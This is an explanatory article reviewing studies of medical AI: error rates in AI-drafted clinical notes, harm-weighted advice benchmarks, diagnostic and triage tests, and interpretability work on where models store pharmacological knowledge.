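GPT-4, the better model, made far fewer inaccurate statements but left out relevant information almost as often. Its omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the current complaint (10%). Its inaccuracies were most common in the care plan, and most of its hallucinations were in the care plan or in a section for other events during the visit.

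Reviewers recorded 48 hallucinations by GPT-4, nearly all of which filled a gap in the note. Fifteen replaced words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities, for example with "headache". Another 27 added follow-up appointments, warnings about when to return, or instructions about medication and aftercare that the note didn't contain. The other six were of different kinds, such as a tender carotid artery that the doctor hadn't recorded.

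Williams and colleagues point out that the invented advice was often appropriate for the diagnosis. It can still do harm, because the next clinician may wrongly assume that someone has warned the patient about a danger sign. Filled-in redactions are more of a research artefact, since a hospital's own system would normally have the full note. When the team stopped counting filled-in redactions and invented follow-up advice as errors, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

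Most errors were minor. One senior doctor rated their potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. The worst error, rated 6, was in a redacted passage, where GPT-4 wrote that a patient with a migraine had vertigo, probably from a stroke. Two omissions were rated 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

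The count of omissions is less certain than the reviewers' initial agreement of 91.9% suggests, because most sections had no omissions. Two people who each flagged 6% of sections at random would agree 89% of the time.

### From sentences to notes

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 proposal for how researchers should report such studies. The rates differ partly because studies count different things. The 1.47% matches the result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which counted sentences. Its 18 experiments, mostly with GPT-4 under different prompts, produced 450 notes on mock consultations. Doctors compared all 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcripts and found 191 that the transcripts didn't support.

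A clinician signs a whole note, and these notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence has the same chance $p$ of containing a hallucination, *independently of the others*, the chance that a note of $n$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35.$$

A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 35% of notes contain at least one. This is fairly close to the 42% that Williams's team found for the same 2023 version of GPT-4, although 42% looks almost 30 times worse than 1.47%.

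The independence assumption is probably wrong, because a confusing consultation or a bad prompt can cause several errors in one note. The same number of errors then affects fewer notes. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 9 for a prompt that skipped the list. Calculating that experiment separately from the rest lowers the overall estimate from 35% to about 31%.

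The reviewers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were much more common, with 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts missing from the notes. Of these omissions, 286 were major, compared with 84 hallucinations. That is 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations per note, so a reviewer who looks only for invented facts would miss most of the major errors.

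Better prompts reduced errors. One revision, which included instructions to record important negative findings and preserve quantities, reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1 across 25 notes. But the team kept refining its prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the best results may not carry over to new patients. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing prompts they were testing.

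### Scribes in real clinics

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI scribe that 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 drafts from their own visits and rated the risk of each error from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
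|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that a patient should continue their current dose of metformin, and the doctor gave this error the highest rating. Another added a plan to start aspirin for ankle pain.

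These error rates are lower than those for GPT-4 in the emergency study, but the method probably missed more errors. The doctors typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, without comparing it with a transcript, so they could easily have missed an omission if they had forgotten the detail too. They completed the form in a median of 38 seconds.

The doctors also left 14.9% of a sample of 960 drafts unedited. If drafts with serious errors were as likely as others to go unedited, about 0.8% of all notes, or about 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number should be lower if doctors tend to edit the drafts that need it. But some edited notes may also have kept a serious error, because a doctor can fix a typo and miss a wrong dose.

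Other clinics report similar problems. In the outpatient trial, 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI-written notes at an orthopaedic clinic. In five of those notes, the scribe had inserted stray background words or fragments of conversation into key parts of the note.

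### The "basilar ganglia"

Google's *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (May 2024) presented new models in the Med-Gemini family for medical images and genetic data. In one example, the model's report on a head scan described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood, but the "basilar ganglia" do not exist. The term resembles the names of two real structures: the *basal ganglia*, a part of the brain that helps control movement, and the *basilar artery*, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

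The neurologist Bryan Moore spotted the error and told Google. According to The Verge, the company first changed the word in its blog post without acknowledging the mistake. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original output and added an explanation. The caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) now describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The research paper still contained the error when The Verge's article appeared in 2025.

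Google's explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that models learn whatever their training text repeats. It also means that models can repeat people's dictation errors in reports written years later. Google says the model correctly found an abnormality that the original radiologist's report missed, and most radiologists would probably guess that the model's report meant the basal ganglia. But doctors usually treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery, so a reader who guessed wrong could make a serious mistake.

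The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. We can't infer from this how often clinicians miss such errors, because few of those people may have read that example closely. But the error should have been unusually easy to catch, since a reader only had to know the name of the structure, whereas catching "left" in place of "right" would have required looking at the scan.

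### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. The rates from Davis suggest why it is hard to avoid. If 5.3% of drafts had serious errors, a doctor would read about 18 drafts without a serious error for each draft with one, and all of them would be fluent. Shah expects the same with shorthand, where clinicians who have seen a program expand "ASA" correctly many times stop reading the expansion and won't notice when it is wrong.

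Doctors also differ greatly in how much they change. At Davis, the average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of this difference is probably style, so it's impossible to tell from the figures who checked carefully. Topaz told Federal Practitioner that omissions are especially easy to miss because the rest of the note still reads coherently. The reader has to remember the visit or go back to the source to notice one.

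Once a clinician signs a note, an error in it can spread. Shah describes a case at Providence in which someone mistakenly recorded a positive pathology result for cancer as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the false result and basing decisions on it. A check for hallucinations would not catch this, because the tool's output agreed with its source. Similarly, if a note contains an invented allergy, the next summary that draws on the note can repeat the allergy and still count as supported by its source.

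*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured this kind of copying in simulated consultations with 20 planted interpreter errors. One scribe copied 11 of them into its notes and the other copied 12. They copied 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in which the interpreter mistranslated the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in which the interpreter mistranslated the clinician, perhaps because they could use the clinician's own words instead.

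### Finding planted errors

A second model could check the first one's work. In *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find errors, using 587 short patient records from a public test set called MEDEC. About half contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong diagnosis, treatment or infecting organism. A model scored a point for marking a correct record as correct, or for identifying both the sentence and the type of error in a faulty one.

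| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.9% |
| Several models combined | 69.0% |
| Always "no error" | about 48% |

The last row is calculated from the mix of records. GPT-4 did no better than a program that never reports an error, although the comparison is a little unfair because models got no credit for finding the right sentence if they named the wrong type of error. GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. Its overall precision was 0.621, so about 38% of its flags were wrong. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.

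A model with a higher MEDEC score might not be much better at finding errors in AI-written notes. MEDEC's records come from medical exam questions, and a model can use its medical knowledge to find the planted errors because they don't fit the rest of the case. The errors that models introduce are often medically plausible, such as listing allergies as "nil known" for a patient with a prawn allergy. Finding those requires comparing the note with the recording or the original chart.

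Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, tested that kind of comparison on summaries of cancer research. They took 1,076 facts from the summaries and had GPT-4o write three altered versions of each, one changed slightly, one changed moderately and one that contradicted the original. They then asked a panel of models to check every version against the summary. The models rejected most of the contradictions but were more likely to accept subtle changes.

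Human experts also checked a sample of the facts, but their agreement with one another was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least four of the five models had to accept a fact, the panel's verdicts agreed better with those of the experts as a group, at 0.67. A panel of models may therefore be a reasonable substitute for one human checker on this task, but neither reliably judges subtle errors.

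### Notes written by people

People also make errors in notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. They describe their own best results as better than human, based mainly on major errors. When minor omissions are included, notes from their two best prompts omitted an average of 3.4 and 2.2 items, so the advantage is smaller but remains. But different reviewers counted the omissions in the two studies, which could explain a gap of this size. In one of Asgari's own experiments, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

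A controlled comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration favoured people more clearly. In the study, described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the human notes higher in every case. Federal Practitioner reports that the largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. Some recordings included background noise, accents or speech through a mask. The clinicians also had no patients to see while they wrote, so their notes may have been better than those they write on a busy day.

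In studies from working hospitals, AI and human notes are closer in quality. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes how Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's were worse for children. Doctors also added more text to their notes when they used the AI.

Human summaries can do worse than models' summaries on a strict test of support. In Stenzl's study, checkers who saw only each paper's title and abstract found no support for 40.6% of the facts in summaries that people wrote for the public, compared with 9.6% in the models' scientific summaries. But the two sets covered different papers, and the human writers often added background to help their readers. This background can be true even if the abstract doesn't mention it.

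A hospital deciding whether to use an AI scribe would benefit most from a comparison of notes clinicians write themselves with AI drafts they have corrected. Taylor Anderson, who studies clinical software at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that would enter the chart. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (2026) likewise found little work that compares real drafts with the notes clinicians sign.

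## From knowing facts to giving safe advice

When a patient taking metformin has an eGFR of 25, someone has to stop the drug, find another way to control the patient's blood sugar, work out why the kidneys are failing and arrange another blood test. A model could correctly state the eGFR limit for metformin, advise stopping the drug and leave out the rest. Every fact in that answer would be right, but a patient who relied on it could go months without treatment for diabetes. Most of the failures in Normand's medication reviews were of this kind, with no factual error.

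### Scoring a plan by the harm it could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores medical advice by how much harm it could cause. A full revision in July 2026 used newer models and a different scoring method, so its scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to keep patients from being identified. Eight language models then proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, both sensible and unwise. The team merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249 management options, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every option, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

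The ratings run from 1 to 9. A good plan should include any option rated 7 or higher, so leaving one out is an error of omission. It should avoid any option rated 3 or lower, so recommending one is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if the option was rated 1 or 9 and all three physicians agreed.

A system's score combines precision $P$ (the share of its recommendations that the physicians approved) with recall $R$ (the share of the necessary actions that it recommended):

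$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Both shares weight a moderate error 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe error 24 times as much. Suppose the physicians had decided that, for the metformin patient, omitting one action (stopping the drug) would be a severe error, omitting another would be moderate, and omitting any of four others would be mild. The weights add up to 36. A plan that includes every action except stopping metformin covers 12 of the 36, so its recall is 0.33. Even with perfect precision, it would score 0.5.

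In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable, but she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, correctly identified that the reaction was severe and that another could be worse, but it wrongly advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication beforehand.

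### What the systems left out

The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across the systems, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern in clinical notes, where major omissions were much more common than major hallucinations.

The figure may overstate how much some of these omissions matter. Another language model graded the replies, and although it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, it was strict, often counting an omission when a reply implied an action without stating it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or follow-up arrangements, which a doctor reading the reply might add without being told. But the list of options also came from language models, so it may lack some important actions that none of the eight models proposed, and the grader would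 not penalize a reply for omitting them.

The researchers also scored a "Do Nothing" plan, which had more potential for harm than the advice of any model they evaluated. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports a 37% rate of potential severe harm for this plan. Doing nothing is an easy baseline to beat, because the primary care doctors had asked for help with these patients and the researchers had selected clinically significant cases. In practice, the alternative to a chatbot's advice is usually a doctor's own judgement or a specialist's reply, perhaps after a long wait.

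### The best systems

Retrieval tools built for clinicians, which search medical articles and guidelines before they answer, scored highest. Four of them (AMBOSS's LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health) did better as a group than four leading general-purpose models. Their scores also fell less when the researchers changed case details that shouldn't affect the advice.

AMBOSS reports that LiSA came first, with a score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. The benchmark is smaller than it looks, too. It has 1,100 items, but these are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a system that fails one version tends to fail the others. With $m$ versions of each case and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ items carry about as much information as

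$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The researchers report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, which makes 1,100 items worth between 116 and 183. A rate of 2.9% in a sample of that size is only three to five cases.

The companies also dispute the ranking. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, reports that Doximity's tool beat OpenEvidence's. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to letting a system retake the test, arguing that an AI with a perfect memory shouldn't get a second attempt at the same exam. The researchers say that one company asked for a repeat because it was updating its system during the first test, and they published both results.

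The researchers also checked for memorisation. They had made 30% of the cases public in June 2026, so they built two systems that had access to the public cases and compared their scores on public and private ones. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed this pattern. The check can't rule out that a company stored the private questions during a first test, although the researchers asked for connections that would keep no data.

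Retrieval itself may not explain the clinical tools' lead. The general-purpose models improved when the prompt asked for a complete management plan, while several of the clinical tools did better without that request. Wu and colleagues suspect that the companies had already written careful instructions into their products. If so, some of the advantage comes from better instructions, which a hospital could also give to a general-purpose model.

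A second model can sometimes supply what the first one missed. When the researchers had models review advice, scores rose by 2.6 percentage points more with a different model as reviewer than with the model that wrote the advice. But the strength of the last reviewer mattered more than whether it was a different model, and a weak one could make the advice worse.

### Whether exam scores predict safety

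The first version of the NOHARM study, from 2025, compared the safety of 31 older models with their scores on other benchmarks. Safety correlated with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (0.61), and on LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences (0.64). The higher correlation accounts for about 41% of the variation in safety between models. Scores on MedQA, the medical exam, did not correlate significantly with safety or the completeness of the advice, but did correlate with restraint, meaning how well models avoided actions that physicians considered doubtful.

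Medical knowledge still matters for safety, since a model that knew no medicine would certainly give worse advice. Most of these models probably had high MedQA scores already, and a real relationship is hard to detect when scores are bunched together. But a hospital choosing between models that all pass the exam would learn little about their safety from which one scored highest.

### Doctors with a model to consult

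In April 2026, the same team ran a randomised trial with 101 practising physicians, most of them in general internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They could use the internet and medical references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. This design compares each doctor with themselves, which matters because doctors vary so much.

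Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but it could have helped more, because many doctors barely used it. Only 72 of the 101 exchanged messages with the assistant, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who sent more messages did no better. The doctors left many appropriate recommendations from the transcripts out of their plans, but they also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did.

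That calculation suggests that doctors and models miss different things, but it doesn't justify accepting every suggestion. The same grader penalised the doctors' plans for anything they didn't write down. A busy doctor may leave out routine follow-up because it seems obvious, in which case the assistant improved the written plan more than the patient's care. The trial measured written plans for reconstructed cases, so it can't show whether patients would have been better off.

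### Diagnosis, one question at a time

Models look much stronger when the task is to name the disease. Microsoft AI announced MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models through a diagnosis, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Science* published a study of the system in October 2026. The benchmark, SDBench, is based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

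An exam question presents all the relevant findings at once, which removes much of the work of diagnosis. In SDBench, the doctor or AI has to ask for the findings, choose which tests to order and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the project, explains that a separate language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases information in response to questions and test orders. MAI-DxO simulates several doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each test against its cost.

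MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in 83% of the cases. General physicians did so in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park Jeong-min's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. It also ordered fewer unnecessary tests, which cut the estimated cost of testing to between a third and half that of existing systems.

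In the 2025 version of the study, putting existing models into this system raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points without changing their stored knowledge. So part of the problem in diagnosis must be that models don't collect the right information or consider enough alternatives, and better organisation can partly fix this.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Park cites TechCrunch's point that they were generalists, whereas specialists or a team would handle cases this hard in a hospital. All the journal cases also ended in a publishable diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would order tests for a rare disease in someone with a cold. The emergency cases partly answer that concern. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) emphasises that the whole study was a simulation and didn't measure what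 happened to patients. MAI-DxO could also score full marks for a diagnosis without recommending any treatment, whereas most of the severe errors in NOHARM come from actions that a plan left out.

In an earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. They tested it at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The records contain the gaps and clutter of ordinary hospital notes, which makes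 the result more relevant to practice. But a model reading a record also benefits from the work of the nurses and doctors who examined the patient and decided what to write down.

The models didn't influence anyone's care in either study. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Park describes that study as under way, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reviews trials in which models matched or beat clinicians and notes that most used simulated or structured cases. It concludes that these trials don't establish safety in real care.

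### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

*Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care. It is particularly important for a consumer chatbot because the user may have no other adviser, and the worst mistake is to tell someone with an emergency to wait. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

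The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, any barriers to getting care, and whether something in the message played down the symptoms. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that, besides missing emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did better with cases of intermediate urgency, and it recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke.

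Playing down the symptoms shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. If 10% of answers would otherwise have been not urgent enough, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 57%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. DHInsights reports that in one case ChatGPT Health described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It had evidently identified the danger, so missing knowledge can't explain the advice.

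Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer*, argue that the 52% depends heavily on how the original researchers asked the question. The original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and told it to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions. In the first version of their reply, they blamed this format rather than the models. They have since dropped that claim because a second experiment with the original cases gave a more complicated result.

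In that experiment, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the 60 cases in several formats. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a letter, accuracy was 84.4%. The differences were much larger in the four cases behind the 52% figure, which were all either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin. The table shows how many answers recommended the emergency department.

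| Case | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

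Where the table gives two numbers, the two models that graded the free answers disagreed. Every free answer that counted as a failure was graded C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But for ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. That is reasonable advice for a first reply, because in a real conversation the patient would report the reading and the model could respond to it.

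The original 52% also rests on only four cases, each presented in 16 versions, which produced 33 failures in 64 answers. Of those failures, 28 were among the 32 answers about asthma and five were among the 32 about ketoacidosis. That figure therefore depends mostly on whether a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department at once. The physicians in the original study thought so, but the doctor who checked the grading for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not.

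Their reply doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. They couldn't test the product because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work, and their main experiment used only the neutral version of each case. When they tested all 16 versions of two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, on two models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and it did worst when the message played down the symptoms. This supports Ramaswamy's finding that a reassuring remark can change a model's advice. That finding is probably more worrying than the 52%, because people with serious symptoms often hope they are minor and may describe them that way.

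### When a patient acts on the answer

In all these triage tests, researchers wrote the messages. Real users have to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues (2026) found that members of the public did worse with a model's help than the model did alone. So even a perfect triage score wouldn't show that people who use the model make good decisions. The physicians in the NOHARM trial also left out good suggestions, despite having the training to recognise them.

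A published case report describes a patient with bromide poisoning who had consulted a chatbot, and it shows how hard it can be to locate the error afterwards. Bromide is chemically similar to the chloride in table salt, but it is toxic to people who eat it regularly. If someone asks what can replace chloride, "bromide" may be a correct answer for a chemical use but dangerous if they plan to eat it. The chatbot's answer to this patient is unknown. It may have recommended eating bromide, given a true answer without asking what it was for, or included a warning that the patient missed.

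## Locating medical knowledge inside a model

A transcript can show that a model gave bad advice, but not how the model arrived at it. Someone with access to the model's weights can investigate further by recording and changing its hidden states. The company that made the model has this access, and so do outside researchers if the model is *open*, meaning anyone can download its weights. Several teams have used this access to look for the parts of a model that handle medical knowledge.

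### Patching one question

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used activation patching on two-choice questions about drug groups. Each test takes three runs:

1. *Clean run.* The question asks which compound is a vasoconstrictor (a substance that narrows blood vessels), ergotamine or araldite. The right answer is A, ergotamine. The researchers save the hidden states.
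2. *Counterfactual run.* The options stay the same, but the question now asks for a bronchoconstrictor, which narrows the airways. The right answer becomes B. (Araldite is an epoxy resin, and the source list includes more than medicines.)
3. *Patched run.* The model gets the bronchoconstrictor question again, but the researchers replace one of its hidden states with the matching one from the clean run.

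If the patched run moves back towards ergotamine, the copied state carried something that affects the choice. To measure this, the researchers take the *logit difference*, LD, which is the model's score for A minus its score for B before it turns the scores into probabilities. The patching effect is

$$P=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

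Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the counterfactual run and 2.5 in the patched run (invented figures). Then $P = (2.5+2)/(4+2) = 0.75$. The patch has restored three-quarters of the original preference, and the model picks ergotamine even though the text specifies a bronchoconstrictor. $P$ is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the preference completely.

### Drug groups

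Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from 2024, answered 90% of these questions correctly. A model could get the same score by recalling 80% of the answers and guessing the rest. The researchers drew the incorrect options at random, so some questions take very little pharmacology to answer.

Khwaja and colleagues found that patching the words that name the drug group had an effect in roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Patching a single feed-forward block did almost nothing, so they patched about ten neighbouring blocks at a time. The largest effect averaged 0.76 at the group's name, close to the 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug groups.

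I think a simpler explanation is that copying the name's hidden states into an early layer is almost the same as retyping the question with that name, since the two questions differ only in the name of the group. The experiment shows that the model has passed on most of the information it uses from the name by about layer ten, because patching the name later has little effect. But the link between vasoconstriction and ergotamine could enter the calculation before or after that point.

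This may also explain why tokens in the middle of a group's name mattered more than the last token, a result the team contrasts with earlier work on general facts. Both questions often share the last word of the name, such as "agents", and copying the early hidden state of a shared word changes little.

Khwaja's team also trained linear probes to separate drug groups with opposite effects, such as alpha-agonists, which activate a receptor, and alpha-antagonists, which block it. When the researchers added up the hidden states of all the tokens in a group's name, the probes were nearly perfect at every layer. They were just as good before the first layer, when the model has only replaced each token with its fixed list of numbers.

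The prompt includes the group's name, and different names contain different tokens, so their sums would differ even if the model's numbers were random. The probes therefore don't show that the model stores information about what an agonist does. Probes on single tokens did much worse, probably because the names share tokens such as "adrenergic" and "alpha". A better test would leave out the groups' names and give the model only drug names, such as phenylephrine (an agonist) and prazosin (an antagonist). If a probe trained on some drugs could sort drugs outside its training set, some pharmacological information would have to come from the model.

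### A map of five models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, tried to map where five open models handle ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They combined patching with three other methods:

- *Layer removal* skips one layer and measures the damage to the answer. GPT-4o rated the damage from 1 to 10 for prompts such as one asking about metformin's side effects.
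- *Weight saliency* estimates how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a known answer, then averages this over a layer.
- *Clustering* checks whether sentences about related things, such as "A patient takes atorvastatin" and the same sentence with another heart drug, produce similar hidden states. The *silhouette score* of a sentence is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance from its own group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. Well-separated groups score close to 1, and overlapping groups score around 0 or below.

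This is the map for Llama3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, numbered from 0:

| Subject | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

The ranges are broad and depend partly on how the researchers chose which layers to mark. For patching, removal and saliency, they marked layers that scored above the 75th percentile, which about a quarter of the layers will always do, even if the scores are noise. Agreement between the methods is better evidence, but for doses the methods disagreed on the exact layers. The map also doesn't apply to other models. In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half of the layers.

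Some of the patching scores for doses don't show where the model stores medical knowledge. One prompt described a patient who took either 5 mg or 100 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine, and the model had to complete it with "stable" or "dead". The effect at the best layer averaged 7.33 ± 12.29 in Qwen-32B, although it should normally lie between 0 and 1. The formula divides by the difference between the clean and counterfactual runs, so it gives huge values when they barely differ. The most likely explanation is that the model hardly distinguished between some of the doses.

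Even a precise map of where a model processes a fact might show only one of several routes to it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied general facts, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. They searched for a minimal set of layers that could process her name and still produce "German". The skipped layers received hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. These minimal sets averaged about five of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

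For more than 80% of the facts, a second, usually deeper set of layers also worked. Hochman and colleagues can't tell whether the models use these alternatives when nobody interferes. But if medical facts behave the same way, a model could still answer correctly after losing a layer it normally relies on, and the removal test would miss that layer's role.

### The break at 18 and the circle of disease

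Marinescu's team also examined how hidden states change as a quantity increases. They gave Llama3.3-70B sentences such as "He is 20 years old" for every age from 1 to 100 and projected the hidden states into two dimensions. At layer 37, the projection had a clear break between ages 17 and 18. The researchers think the model has learned to separate teenagers from adults and might be biased in how it treats young people.

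A break at 18 could accurately reflect the training text, because the law and many drug labels and guidelines change at that age, even though nothing in a patient's body changes on that birthday. The projection method, UMAP, could also exaggerate the gap, since it preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances. Testing whether the break affects care would require changing a patient's age from 17 to 18 in otherwise identical charts and comparing the model's advice.

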